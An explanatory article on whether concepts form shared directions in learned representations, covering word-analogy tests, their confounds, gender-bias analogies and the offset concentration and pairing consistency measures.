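# Shared directions of change in learned representations, from word analogies to counterfactual vectors

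## What a shared direction of change means

A neural network can only compute with numbers, so it first has to turn a word, sentence or photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The numbers in this list, or vector, are the coordinates of a point. Some points lie close together, others far apart, and an arrow leads from any point to any other. Word2vec, a program behind some of the best-known word embeddings, learns the coordinates by adjusting them until they predict which words occur near which others in a large body of text. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) uses a word2vec set that gives 300 coordinates to each of 3 million English words and phrases.

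Much research on the geometry of learned representations tests whether the same change to an item always moves its vector in the same way. If the difference between a country's vector and its capital's were the same for every country, that difference would encode "capital of". This question is part of a wider idea, the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent concepts as directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 5 papers that had used the phrase by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025. The hypothesis is attractive partly because researchers may be able to detect a concept with a simple measurement, or change it by adding a vector, if the concept is a direction.

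### Differences and the angle between them

Two invented coordinates per word are enough to show the arithmetic. Let France be (1, 1), Paris (2, 3), China (4, 1) and Beijing (6, 2). The difference vector, or offset, is the vector of the changed item minus the vector of the original, one coordinate at a time:

Paris − France = (1, 2)

Beijing − China = (2, 1)

Both arrows point up and to the right, but not in quite the same direction. Cosine similarity measures how closely their directions agree. To calculate it, we multiply the matching coordinates and add the products, which gives 1·2 + 2·1 = 4, then divide by the product of the arrows' lengths, which are both √5 by Pythagoras. The result is 4/5 = 0.8, the cosine of an angle of about 37 degrees. Arrows pointing the same way score 1, perpendicular arrows 0 and opposite arrows −1, whatever their lengths. Researchers also use the cosine between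 two words' own vectors to measure how alike the words are. For France and China in this example it is 0.86, but that doesn't measure whether the two steps from country to capital agree.

Whether 0.8 is high depends on the number of dimensions. Two arrows drawn at random on a sheet of paper are often close to parallel, but two random vectors in 300 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, with a cosine typically about 0.06 from zero. A cosine of 0.3 would therefore be remarkable in 300 dimensions but not on paper, so any claim of a "shared direction" needs a baseline. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared their difference vectors with random vectors in 300 dimensions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, used the differences between 100,000 random pairs of real words. This comparison is more demanding because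 real word vectors do not spread evenly in all directions, so even unrelated differences can partly align.

The cosine also depends on the scale of the axes. Stretching the second axis tenfold turns the toy differences into (1, 20) and (2, 10), whose cosine is 0.99, even though the words and the steps between them are the same. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, sort the usual measurements by which transformations leave them unchanged. A stretch or a shear keeps parallel arrows parallel but changes angles and lengths. This matters for language models because, as Park and colleagues show, one can transform the output word vectors in this way, make a compensating change to the vectors for the preceding text, and leave every prediction of the model unchanged. Training therefore does not determine which angles are right. Park and colleagues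 propose measuring angles differently, with the causal inner product. Exactly parallel differences would stay parallel under any such change, but measured differences are never exactly parallel, so every cosine in this literature depends on a choice of scale.

### Three grades of the claim

"The differences share a direction" can mean several things, and they vary in strength.

In the weakest version, all the differences lie in a small subspace, meaning a line or plane through the origin, or another flat region with far fewer dimensions than the whole space. For example, if the toy words had a third coordinate, the differences from country to capital could be (1, 2, 0) for France, (2, 1, 0) for China and (−1, 1, 0) for Japan. The differences for France and Japan would have a cosine of only 0.32, but all three would lie in the plane where the third coordinate is zero. Any two differences fit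 in a common plane, so the claim is informative only when there are more pairs than dimensions in the subspace.

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested something like this on ten gender pairs, including she–he, daughter–son and Mary–John. They found that the line that best fits the ten differences (the first principal component) accounted for most of the variation among them. The drop in explained variation from the first component to the second was far steeper than for ten random vectors. They called this line the gender direction, but allowed that gender could occupy more than one dimension. The line left a good deal of the variation unexplained, and the ten differences still point in different directions.

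A stronger claim is that the differences have the same direction but not necessarily the same length. If Beijing were at (6, 5), its difference from China would be (2, 4), twice the step from France to Paris, and the cosine between the two differences would be 1. Park and colleagues use this version in their definition, which requires each difference to equal the concept's direction multiplied by a positive number that may vary from pair to pair. The number must be positive because a negative one would give the opposite change, from capital to country.

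Strongest of all is the claim that the differences are the same vector. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, call this a linear analogy: there is one vector **r** such that adding **r** to the first word of any pair gives the second. Geometers call the operation a translation. With Beijing at (5, 3) both steps are (1, 2), and a line of algebra shows what shape the four points make. If

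Paris − France = Beijing − China,

then moving terms across gives

Beijing − Paris = China − France,

and both sides of that second equation are (3, 0). Opposite sides of the figure are equal and parallel, so it is a parallelogram. Equal lengths would not be enough by themselves. Fold a paper parallelogram along its diagonal and all four sides keep their lengths, but the opposite sides are no longer parallel.

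Only the strongest version guarantees that adding the step from one pair to the starting point of another gives the right answer. If Beijing is at (6, 5), adding the French step to China gives (5, 3), halfway to Beijing, even though the two differences are parallel.

### The parallelogram in psychology

The parallelogram came from psychology, decades before word2vec. In *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973) proposed that people hold concepts in memory as points in a space, and that "A is to B as C is to D" means that the arrow from A to B equals the arrow from C to D. When D is missing, the ideal answer is at the point C + B − A, and people are more likely to choose options closer to it. They illustrated the rule with eight kinship terms at the corners of a cube. With son at (0, 0, 0), the answer to "son is to daughter as uncle is to what?" is at (1, 1, 1), the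 corner for aunt.

Rumelhart and Abrahamson ran their test on a map of 30 mammals made by the psychologist Nancy Henley. Her subjects had rated how different each pair of animals was on a scale from 0 to 10, and a scaling program had placed the animals in three dimensions, roughly size, ferocity and humanness, so that the distances matched the ratings. Rumelhart and Abrahamson drew animals at random to make 30 problems of the type "rat is to pig as goat is to what?", each with four options at increasing distances from the ideal point. The 35 students who took the test chose the nearest option first 70.9% of the time and the farthest first 4.6% of the time. Guessing would have given 25% for each.

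Their next experiment tested a more central claim of the theory, that people's choices among a given set of options depend only on the ideal point. Two quite different problems can have the same ideal point, as "gorilla is to deer as bear is to what?" and "beaver is to sheep as dog is to what?" do on Henley's map. If the claim is right, people who see the same options should choose alike in both. They mostly did, but the two sets of answers differed somewhat more than chance would explain. Rumelhart and Abrahamson traced most of the excess to a few problems and accepted the model as a first approximation.

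The map in these experiments came from human judgments of similarity, without text or a neural network. The test was also lenient by later standards, because each problem had its own arrow, which had to fit only one other pair of animals. A shared direction requires the same arrow to recur across dozens of pairs with the same relation.

According to *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (2017), the parallelogram model had only a handful of applications for decades. Word embeddings revived it, but a 2020 study by Peterson, Chen and Griffiths cast doubt on it as psychology. Simple similarity rules, such as answering with a word close to C, described the full range of people's completions better than the parallelogram did. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) gave the same 846 problems to six language models.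 Human raters scored the answers of five of the models higher than the human answers, by at most 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. The models' answers also fitted the parallelogram better in GloVe, another widely used set of word vectors. The models' lead disappeared when only the most common answers were compared, since much of it came from a long tail of poor human answers. Liu and colleagues conclude that the parallelogram describes which analogies people judge to be good, even if it describes poorly how people come up with them. These results are evidence about people's judgments and GloVe's geometry, but they don't show what happens inside the six models.

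### Counterfactual pairs and what else they change

A researcher can attribute a difference vector to one concept only if the two items differ in that concept and agree in everything else. Such items form a counterfactual pair. Park and colleagues treat a concept as anything that can change in isolation, and give (man, woman) and (king, queen) as pairs for the change from male to female. Adding the French words *roi* and *reine* to "king" and "queen" makes a set of four in which language and gender vary independently. Their example for whole sentences is "He is the monarch of England" and the same sentence with "She", but they concede that sentence pairs that strictly meet their definition are hard to find.

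Single words are not much easier. King and queen differ in gender, but also in how often each occurs and in their other meanings, since "queen" can also refer to a bee or a rock band. Bolukbasi and colleagues write that gender differences "are not parallel in practice", and give three reasons. Different pairs carry different social associations. Many words have extra senses, as in "to grandfather a regulation", where "grandmother" has no matching use. And word counts from any finite body of text are noisy.

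Changing how often a word appears in the training text can change its difference vectors even when its meaning stays the same. In *Double-Hard Debias*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) trained GloVe vectors on a large English corpus, then doubled the sentences that contain "boy" and trained again. The length of the boy–girl difference changed by 5.8%. The man–woman difference changed by 1.8%, which gives a rough idea of how much retraining alone changes a pair. The cosines between boy–girl and the other gender differences also shifted more than the remaining cosines, and doubling the sentences that contain "daughter" had the same effect. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) reports a starker case for a related measurement, the gender association of single words in GloVe. When "he" is rare enough in the training text, "war" and "battle" are measured as more female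 than "hostess".

Such contamination can hide a shared direction or create a false one. Suppose that moving from a country to its capital adds (1, 2) to the first two coordinates, and that the third coordinate reflects how common the word is. If Paris is more common than France but Beijing is less common than China, the differences might be (1, 2, 2) and (1, 2, −2). Their cosine is 1/9, close to perpendicular, although the part that concerns capitals is identical. Averaging them removes the frequency component and recovers (1, 2, 0). Now suppose that both capitals are more common than their countries, and both differences are (1, 2, 2). Their cosine is 1, but the average still contains the whole frequency component. Averaging over more pairs reduces the effect of quirks in individual words, but it doesn't remove a side effect that is the same in every pair.

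Even a clean pair of words may not show which concept the difference between them represents, because one pair can illustrate several concepts at once, as *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out. Some concepts, such as truthfulness, have no natural word pairs.

### Three kinds of space and three separate findings

Researchers have looked for shared directions in three kinds of space. The first is the space of fixed word vectors, such as those of word2vec and GloVe, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. Here researchers measure how closely the differences between word pairs align, and whether adding one pair's difference to another word's vector gives a vector close to the expected word's. The second is the space of vectors inside a language model, which computes new ones for each text. Researchers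 compare the differences between paired words or sentences and check whether adding a vector changes what the model writes. The third is the latent space of an image generator, which turns a point in that space into a picture. Researchers test whether moving the point in a fixed direction makes the same visible change, such as adding a smile, across many pictures.

In all three, these are separate findings: differences are parallel, adding a vector works as an edit, and no other direction would work. Park and colleagues prove that the first two are connected under their definitions, but Lee and colleagues note that the proofs cover only the last layer of a language model. Elsewhere the connection needs its own evidence, because differences could be perfectly parallel along a direction that the rest of the network does not use, and adding the vector would then not change the output.

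Many directions can produce the same successful edit, so success does not show that a direction is special. For example, a classifier might label a picture "smiling" when its two coordinates add up to more than 10. Adding (2, 0) to a picture at (4, 5) changes its label, but so does adding (0, 2), which is perpendicular, or a step of the same length in any direction between them. None of these directions has to match the average difference between real smiling and unsmiling faces.

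Published work can conflate different findings. Yao and colleagues give the example of a study by Arditi and colleagues of how language models refuse requests. That study computed one vector as the difference between two averages. In one experiment, it added the vector at its full length to the model's internal state. In another, it rescaled the vector to length 1 and removed that direction from the internal state. Both interventions worked, and the study reported both as evidence for a single refusal direction. But the vector's length affects the result of adding it but not of removing its direction, so the two experiments support different claims.

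## The word analogy test and what it confounds

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig turned the parallelogram into a test of word vectors. A program must pick the missing word in an analogy from all the words it has vectors for, whereas Rumelhart and Abrahamson's students chose from four animals. Many researchers took the high scores as evidence that word vectors encode relations as shared directions, but later work showed that a program can get many of the answers right for reasons other than shared directions.

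### From question to score

In "France is to Paris as China is to what?", A is France, B is Paris and C is China. In the toy coordinates from earlier, they are at (1, 1), (2, 3) and (4, 1), and Beijing is at (6, 2). The program first calculates the same ideal point as Rumelhart and Abrahamson's rule:

C + (B − A) = (4, 1) + (1, 2) = (5, 3)

With real vectors, this target point almost never coincides with a word's vector. The program therefore ranks every word in its vocabulary by its cosine with the target, removes A, B and C, and gives the top remaining word as its answer. Here that is Beijing, with a cosine of 0.976. France is close behind at 0.970, but it could not have been the answer because it is one of the question words. Only the exact expected word counts as correct, so a synonym is a mistake.

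The original test had 8,000 questions, all on grammar, such as "good is to best as smart is to what?". *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced a larger set, usually called the Google test set, with 19,544 questions in 14 categories. Just over half are on grammar (great–greater) and most of the others are on facts (Angola–kwanza). Each question combines two word pairs from the same list, compiled by hand, so a list of 68 American cities and their states was enough for about 2,500 questions.

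They also compared several training methods on the same text. Vectors from a recurrent neural network, the kind used in the original test, gave the right answer to 9% of the factual questions and 36% of the grammatical ones. Skip-gram, one of the two word2vec methods, reached 55% and 59%. A larger skip-gram model, with 1,000 dimensions and trained on 6 billion words of news, reached 65.6% overall, while random guessing would have scored almost zero. Averaging the difference vectors of ten example pairs, instead of using one pair, raised the accuracy of the best models by about 10 percentage points, presumably because it evened out the quirks of individual words.

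*Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) plots the 1,000-dimensional vectors of countries and their capitals in two dimensions. The lines from country to capital run in roughly the same direction, although the model was trained without labels showing which cities are capitals. But the plot shows only the two dimensions along which the points vary most, as found by principal component analysis. If countries lie in one region of the space and capitals in another, one of these dimensions may mainly separate the two groups. The lines between the groups would then look roughly parallel even if they joined each country to the wrong capital.

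### What the score adds together

The dot product of the target and a candidate answer D is their cosine before the division by the lengths. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, split this dot product into three parts. Writing D as C + (D − C) in one of the terms gives

(C + B − A)·D = C·D + (B − A)·(D − C) + (B − A)·C

In the toy example, the numbers are 36 = 26 + 4 + 6. The 26 depends on how similar Beijing is to China. The 4 depends on how well the step from China to Beijing agrees with the step from France to Paris, which is what the test is supposed to measure. The 6 doesn't involve the answer, so it is the same for every candidate.

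Fournier and colleagues then calculated the average size of the three terms for each of forty relations, using Google's published word2vec vectors. The similarity between C and D was the largest. The agreement between the two differences was positive on average for every relation, but almost always smaller than the similarity between the words.

A candidate can therefore win just because it is close to C. Suppose that Beijing is at (5, 0), and that the only other candidates are Japan at (1, 4) and Tokyo at (2, 6). The step from China to Beijing is now (1, −1). Its cosine with the French step is −0.32, so the two steps are more than a right angle apart and nowhere near parallel. The program still correctly answers Beijing, which has a cosine of 0.86 to the target, against 0.76 for Tokyo and 0.71 for Japan.

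Closeness is relevant to the hypothesis, because if Paris and France differed only in that one is the capital of the other, they should be similar in every other respect. But they could also be similar because they appear in the same news stories, and we can't tell which from the score.

### Answering without the difference

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tested how much of the accuracy depends on adding the difference by answering the Google questions with several other rules. One picks the word nearest to C and uses neither A nor B. Another picks the word most similar to B and C together, without A. A third subtracts the difference from C instead of adding it. All of them exclude the three question words, as the standard test does.

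The results were most striking for plurals. In "banana is to bananas as dog is to what?", the word nearest to "dog" may well be "dogs", and picking the nearest word gave the correct answer to 70% of the plural questions. Applying the singular-to-plural change in reverse still gave the correct answer to 45%. A high score on plurals may therefore only mean that plurals are close to their singulars.

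The standard rule did better than these shortcuts in every category, but the margin varied widely. Linzen tested three sets of skip-gram vectors, each trained to predict a different number of neighbouring words on each side. The table gives the average accuracy in percent. The last two columns are the standard rule's accuracy minus the margins Linzen reports.

| Neighbouring words on each side | Standard rule | Most similar to B and C | Nearest to C |
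|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53 | 12 | 11 |
| 5 | 60 | 31 | 24 |
| 10 | 58 | 32 | 25 |

The difference contributes most for the vectors with the lowest accuracy, so someone who used the test to choose vectors with consistent differences would have picked the wrong set.

Linzen also reversed the questions, so that "Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?" became "Greece is to Athens as Norway is to what?". Reversal flips both difference vectors and leaves the angle between them unchanged, so a pure measure of parallelism would give the same result in both directions. Yet accuracy fell by 11 points on average, with larger drops for the capitals of well-known countries (from 90% to 53%) and for American cities and states (from 69% to 17%). The drop for cities arises partly because a state has many cities, and no single vector can lead from it to all of them. This doesn't explain the drop for capitals,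 because each country is matched with one capital.

Across the 14 categories, the changes in accuracy after reversal had a correlation of 0.72 with the changes for the rule that picks the word nearest to C. This is probably because the words around a country are arranged differently from those around a capital, so the right answer is the nearest neighbour more often in one direction than in the other. Linzen suggests that some classes of words have sparser surroundings, with fewer competitors for the right answer. *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) reports a result that is hard to reconcile with Linzen's suggestion: accuracy on a different test set was higher when the correct answer had many close neighbours. Rogers and colleagues call this counter-intuitive, and neither paper establishes what kind of surroundings make a question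 easy.

### Why the question words have to go

The test fails unless the question words are removed from the candidate answers. When Linzen left them in, the top word was C in 93% of cases and B in another 5%, so the answer to "France is to Paris as China is to what?" would nearly always be "China".

Rogers and colleagues concluded that the difference vector is usually too short to move the target away from C, but Fournier and colleagues argue convincingly against this. The differences within a relation have similar lengths, so if the step from China to Beijing is long enough to reach Beijing, the step from France to Paris is long enough too. The differences are about as long as the word vectors, and the problem is that they point in different directions.

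The angle that would be needed is easy to work out if all word vectors have length 1. The correct answer D then ranks above C only if

(B − A)·(D − C) > 1 − cos(C, D)

For vectors of length 1, the right-hand side is half the squared length of D − C. If the two differences are equally long, the cosine between them must therefore exceed 0.5, an angle of less than 60 degrees. A cosine of 0.3 is remarkably high in 300 dimensions, but the program would still rank "China" above "Beijing". A relation can therefore have a shared direction and still fail the test completely if the question words remain among the candidate answers. Fournier and colleagues conclude that the test is flawed, but they use a separate measure, pairing consistency, to show that several standard sets of word vectors do encode regular relations.

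### Changing the scoring rule

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, had already taken the score apart in another way. If all word vectors have length 1, ranking candidates by their cosine with the target is the same as ranking them by

cos(D, C) − cos(D, A) + cos(D, B)

So the program looks for a word that is similar to C and B but not to A. Because the score is a sum, one large term can outweigh the others. For "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", the program answers "Mosul", a large Iraqi city. Iraq is slightly more similar to England than Mosul is (0.153 against 0.130), since Iraq and England are both countries. But Mosul is much more similar to Baghdad than Iraq is (0.755 against 0.631), which gives Mosul the higher total.

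Levy and Goldberg proposed multiplying the similarities instead:

cos(D, C) × cos(D, B) / (cos(D, A) + 0.001)

The small constant prevents division by zero. With the cosines above, Iraq now scores 0.74 and Mosul 0.69. On the Google test set, the new rule raised the accuracy of word2vec vectors from 62.7% to 66.7%. For vectors that Levy and Goldberg had built from counts of neighbouring words, without a neural network, accuracy rose from 45.1% to 68.2%. The vectors and the differences between them had not changed, so this 23-point gain came entirely from the scoring rule. That makes it hard to read any single accuracy figure as a measure of how parallel the differences are.

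The rule that seems closest to the hypothesis ignores the target point and picks the word D for which D − C is most nearly parallel to B − A. Levy and Goldberg also tested this rule, and accuracy for word2vec fell to 14.5% on the Google questions and 9.3% on the original grammar questions, where the standard rule had scored 54.0%.

This doesn't show that the differences aren't parallel, because a rule that uses only direction accepts words at any distance. In the toy example with Beijing at (5, 0), it would pick Tokyo, because the arrow from China to Tokyo is the closest in direction to the French step, with a cosine of 0.66. For "man is to woman as king is to what?", Levy and Goldberg expect it to find words that are female but not necessarily royal. With a vocabulary of almost 190,000 words, some wrong word will often lie in a slightly better direction than the right one.

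Direction alone does better than the standard rule when there are only a few candidates. In another task, the program ranked a few dozen given word pairs by how well they fitted a relation such as king–crown. Direction alone reached 44.8%, against 38.5% for the standard rule. The words in each pair were already related, so closeness helped less.

Levy and Goldberg also found that many errors came from a few words the program repeated. With the multiplicative rule and word2vec vectors, "Fresno" was the wrong answer to 82 questions about cities and states. Wrong answers repeated at least ten times for the same relation accounted for 39% of all errors. This suggests that the program often finds the right kind of word, such as a place, but not the one that belongs to C.

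### A harder set of questions

The average score also depends on which relations are in the test. In Linzen's experiments, the accuracy of the standard rule ranged from 13% to 90% across categories. The Google set is weighted heavily towards geography, and about a quarter of its questions are on capitals alone.

*Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced a more balanced test, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). It has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, which combine into about 98,000 questions. Ten relations are inflections (student–students), ten are derived words (happy–happiness), ten are based on meaning, such as synonyms and opposites, and ten are facts about the world. According to Rogers and colleagues, the best GloVe vectors score under 30% on BATS, although GloVe had reached 75% on the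 Google set.

Rogers and colleagues looked for the reason in the distances between words and found that, with both GloVe and word2vec, accuracy fell as the correct answer got further from C. Accuracy was about seven times as high for inflections as for derived words. They point out that "man" and "woman" go with many of the same verbs, while "happy" and "happiness" are different parts of speech and appear in different contexts.

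The test itself causes some of the low scores. In "snow is to white as sugar is to what?", the right answer is "white", but the program can't answer with a word from the question. The same problem affects questions about the languages of countries and the young of animals. Rogers and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a method that learned from examples recovered some of the relations that the standard rule had missed, so the vectors contained information that adding a difference vector didn't retrieve.

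All these scores are for fixed word vectors from the 2010s. They don't necessarily apply to the vectors inside a language model, but results vary by relation there too. According to Lee and colleagues, Merullo and colleagues (2025) studied two language models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B, and found linear representations of relations whose words often occur together, such as country and capital, but not of rarer combinations, such as companies and their chief executives.

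### "Man is to doctor as woman is to nurse"

Researchers have also used analogies to look for social bias in word vectors, but excluding the question words can create the result they find. Bolukbasi and colleagues gave "doctor is to man as nurse is to woman" as an example of a stereotype when they asked people to rate analogies. Because "doctor" is one of the question words, the standard program could never have answered "doctor" for the woman, even if "doctor" had scored highest.

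Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, removed the restriction that stops analogy programs from returning words in the question, and repeated the queries on Google's word2vec vectors. For "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", the answer changes from "gynecologist" to "doctor". With "he" and "she" instead of "man" and "woman", it changes from "nurse" to "doctor". "Homemaker", the answer in the title of Bolukbasi and colleagues' paper, changes to "computer programmer".

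These new answers do not show that the vectors are free of bias. Without the exclusion, accuracy on the Google test set falls from 74% to 21%, mostly because the program repeats one of the question words. For example, it gives "man is to king as woman is to king". A program that tends to repeat question words would probably have answered "doctor" whether or not the vectors were biased. Nissim and colleagues say that word vectors do contain human biases, which other methods have measured, but that analogies are probably the wrong tool for finding them.

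Another method, from Bolukbasi and colleagues, looks for pairs of words whose difference is parallel to that between "he" and "she", and accepts only pairs that are close together. It gives "nurse" as the partner of "doctor" even when Nissim and colleagues lift the restrictions. But this method can't pair "doctor" with itself either, because the difference would be zero and have no direction. Its results also depend on the size of the vocabulary. With "man" and "woman", it pairs "doctor" with "midwife" if it considers only the 50,000 most frequent words. With a larger vocabulary, the partner is "gynecologist", which was excluded before because it is the 51,839th most frequent word.

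Which answers researchers choose to publish can matter even more. In a 2019 paper, Manzini and colleagues reported "Christian is to familial as Muslim is to warzone" as a biased analogy. When Nissim and colleagues ran the query on the same five sets of vectors, the top answers included "familial", "domestic" and "marital", while "warzone" ranked 7,172nd on average.

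## Comparing the difference vectors themselves

The result of an analogy test depends both on how well two difference vectors agree and on how close the words are to each other. A more direct method is to calculate the difference vector of every word pair in a relation and take the cosine between every two of these vectors. Each relation in the BATS test set has 50 word pairs, which give 1,225 cosines. Fournier and colleagues call the average of these cosines the offset concentration score. It is 1 if all the difference vectors point in exactly the same direction.

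The measured scores are far below 1, so on average the difference vectors are closer to perpendicular than to parallel. With Google's word2vec vectors, the average is .295 for inflections such as student–students, which corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, and it is lower for the other types of relation. Kennedy, Schofield and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes*, found averages of .05 to .11 on BATS across 19 sets of word vectors. They allowed several correct answers per word, whereas Fournier and colleagues kept only the first, which may partly explain why their averages are lower.

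Completely random word pairs are too easy a baseline for judging these low averages. Fournier and colleagues found a concentration of .000 for such pairs, so compared with them, even .031, the average for relations such as synonyms and opposites, would suggest a shared direction.

### Two clusters are enough

With the first toy coordinates, the two steps from country to capital have a cosine of 0.8. If we pair each country with the other's capital instead, the step from France to Beijing is (5, 1), the step from China to Paris is (−2, 2), and their cosine is −0.55. The high cosine therefore depends on pairing the words correctly.

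If both capitals move up by 10, to (2, 13) and (6, 12), and the countries stay where they are, the cosine for the right pairs rises to 0.995. For the wrong pairs it rises to 0.83, which is higher than the right pairs scored before the move. The countries now lie in one region and the capitals in another, and any arrow from a country to a capital points roughly upwards.

We can see why by splitting each word's vector into the average for its class and whatever is particular to the word:

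Paris − France = (average capital − average country) + (particulars of Paris − particulars of France)

The first bracket is the same for every pair, whether or not it is correctly matched. If the two classes are far apart, this bracket dominates and makes all the differences roughly parallel. This class-level parallelism shows only that capitals differ from countries. The second bracket depends on the matching. If the particulars of Paris and France are the same, they cancel, and if this happens for every correct pair, all the correct differences are equal. France and Beijing have different particulars, so these do not cancel. Only this pair-level parallelism is evidence for a direction from each country to its own capital.

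Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, argues that training word vectors on neighbouring words gives us no reason to expect difference vectors to match from pair to pair. Words that occur in similar contexts end up close together, so "Dane", "Frenchman" and "Spaniard" form one group and "Danish", "French" and "Spanish" another. Swapping the vectors of "Frenchman" and "Spaniard" would leave the average similarity within their group unchanged, but it would break the analogies. Schluter concludes that analogies in such vectors arise more or less by chance. That goes too far, because "Dane" and "Danish" also share contexts related to Denmark, which could give them similar positions within their groups. The argument does show that grouping alone doesn't guarantee matching difference vectors.

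The average of the difference vectors doesn't depend on which capital is paired with which country, because it equals the average capital vector minus the average country vector. In the toy example, with the capitals moved up, both the right and the wrong pairs have an average difference of (1.5, 11.5). Mikolov and colleagues averaged ten example pairs to answer analogy questions, and scrambling the pairs would have given them the same vector. Such a vector can lead from the region of countries to the region of capitals, but which capital ranks first depends on where the country lies.

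### Shuffling the pairs

To measure pair-level parallelism, Fournier and colleagues compare the true pairs of a relation with shuffled pairs. They keep the first words in place and randomly reassign the second words, avoiding the true pairs, so France might be paired with Ottawa and China with London. The shuffled set has the same countries and capitals, so the distance between the two classes stays the same. They then calculate all the cosines between the shuffled differences, as they do for the true ones.

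The pairing consistency score is the probability that a randomly chosen cosine from the true set is higher than a randomly chosen one from the shuffled set. Suppose the true cosines are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the shuffled ones are 0.4, 0.1 and 0. The true cosine is higher in seven of the nine possible comparisons, so the score is 7/9, or .78. A score of 1 means every true cosine is higher than every shuffled one, and .5 means the matching makes no difference. Below .5, the true differences are less parallel than the shuffled ones. Fournier and colleagues repeat the comparison with 50 different shuffles and average the results.

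The score depends on how much the two sets overlap, so it doesn't measure the size of the effect. If the true cosines were all .21 and the shuffled ones all .20, the score would be a perfect 1. So we also need the concentration of both sets. The figures below are for Google's word2vec vectors, averaged over the ten BATS relations of each type.

| Type of relation | Concentration, true pairs | Concentration, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
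|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional (student–students) | .295 | .111 | .851 |
| Derivational (happy–happiness) | .156 | .088 | .679 |
| Encyclopedic (France–Paris) | .198 | .170 | .559 |
| Lexicographic (synonyms, opposites) | .031 | .015 | .539 |

For inflections, pairing the words correctly adds .184 to the concentration, and the cosine between two difference vectors from correct pairs is higher than one from shuffled pairs 85% of the time. This is good evidence of parallelism at the level of individual pairs. For encyclopedic relations, correct pairing adds only .028. About 86% of the concentration remains when each country is paired with the wrong capital.

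Nonsense pairs can have a higher concentration than real ones. When Fournier and colleagues combined the first words from one encyclopedic relation with the second words from another, the average concentration was .260. Replacing the first words with random words gave .204, so a tight cluster at one end is enough to produce concentration. The pairing consistency of all these artificial sets was between .499 and .501. Concentration alone would rank encyclopedic relations above derivational ones, but matching the words correctly matters much more for derivational ones.

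Capitals are only one of the ten encyclopedic relations, and Fournier and colleagues give no separate score for them. Another of the ten pairs things with their colours, and because many things share a colour, shuffling changes less there. The score for capitals alone could therefore be higher than the published average of .559, but we can't tell from the average whether it is.

Other sets of vectors have similar weaknesses. Fournier and colleagues also tested GloVe and two sets that draw on more than running text: dict2vec, which uses dictionary definitions, and Numberbatch, which uses a graph of general knowledge called ConceptNet. They also tested the fixed vectors that the language models BERT and GPT-2 use to represent each word or piece of a word before processing its context. The table gives the pairing consistency scores.

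| Vectors | Inflectional | Derivational | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | .851 | .679 | .559 | .539 |
| GloVe | .860 | .710 | .623 | .550 |
| dict2vec | .700 | .630 | .628 | .534 |
| Numberbatch | .924 | .805 | .674 | .552 |
| BERT | .821 | .632 | .569 | .517 |
| GPT-2 | .651 | .732 | .513 | .508 |

Numberbatch scores highest for every type of relation, yet it did badly on the standard analogy test, with an accuracy of 36% on inflections compared with 69% for word2vec.

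Fournier and colleagues found that pairing consistency tends to be higher for relations whose paired words are more similar. This follows from the two brackets above. When Paris and France have more in common apart from their class, more cancels in the subtraction, so a larger share of the difference lies along the common direction. But unlike analogy accuracy, pairing consistency rises with closeness only if the true differences become more parallel than the shuffled ones.

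### Why an average looks more parallel than its parts

Many researchers compare each difference with the average direction instead of with the other differences. This gives much higher cosines from the same data. For example, two perpendicular vectors of equal length have a cosine of 0 with each other, but each is 45 degrees from their average, a cosine of .71.

Fournier and colleagues work out the general case. First scale all N differences to length 1, so that none counts for more than another, and average them. The squared length of the average is the sum of all N² dot products between the differences, divided by N². The N products of a difference with itself are each 1, and the other N(N − 1) have an average of c, the concentration. The squared length is therefore

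1/N + c(N − 1)/N

The mean cosine between the differences and their average direction equals the length of the average, which is the square root of this expression.

For 50 pairs with no concentration, it is √(1/50), or about .14. For ten such pairs it is .32, even though the differences have no direction in common. For 50 pairs with a concentration of .198, the figure for encyclopedic relations, it is .46.

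*Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (Ri, Lee and Verma, 2023) reports both kinds of score for vectors trained on a 2023 copy of Wikipedia. On BATS, its skip-gram vectors had a mean cosine of .433 with the average direction. If each relation has 50 pairs, that corresponds to a concentration of only about .17, the same as the average of the four word2vec figures above. Their pairing consistency of .675 is also close to the word2vec average of .657, so new training on different text gave similar results.

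Part of the rise from .198 to .46 is circular, because each difference helps to determine the average it is then compared with. Calculating the average from some pairs and measuring the cosine on others, called held-out pairs, removes this circularity. If the differences are unrelated, this lowers the expected cosine from .14 to 0. With a concentration of .198, leaving out one pair at a time lowers the mean cosine only from .46 to about .43, so most of the rise is not circular. It occurs because the average is a better estimate of the common direction than any single difference.

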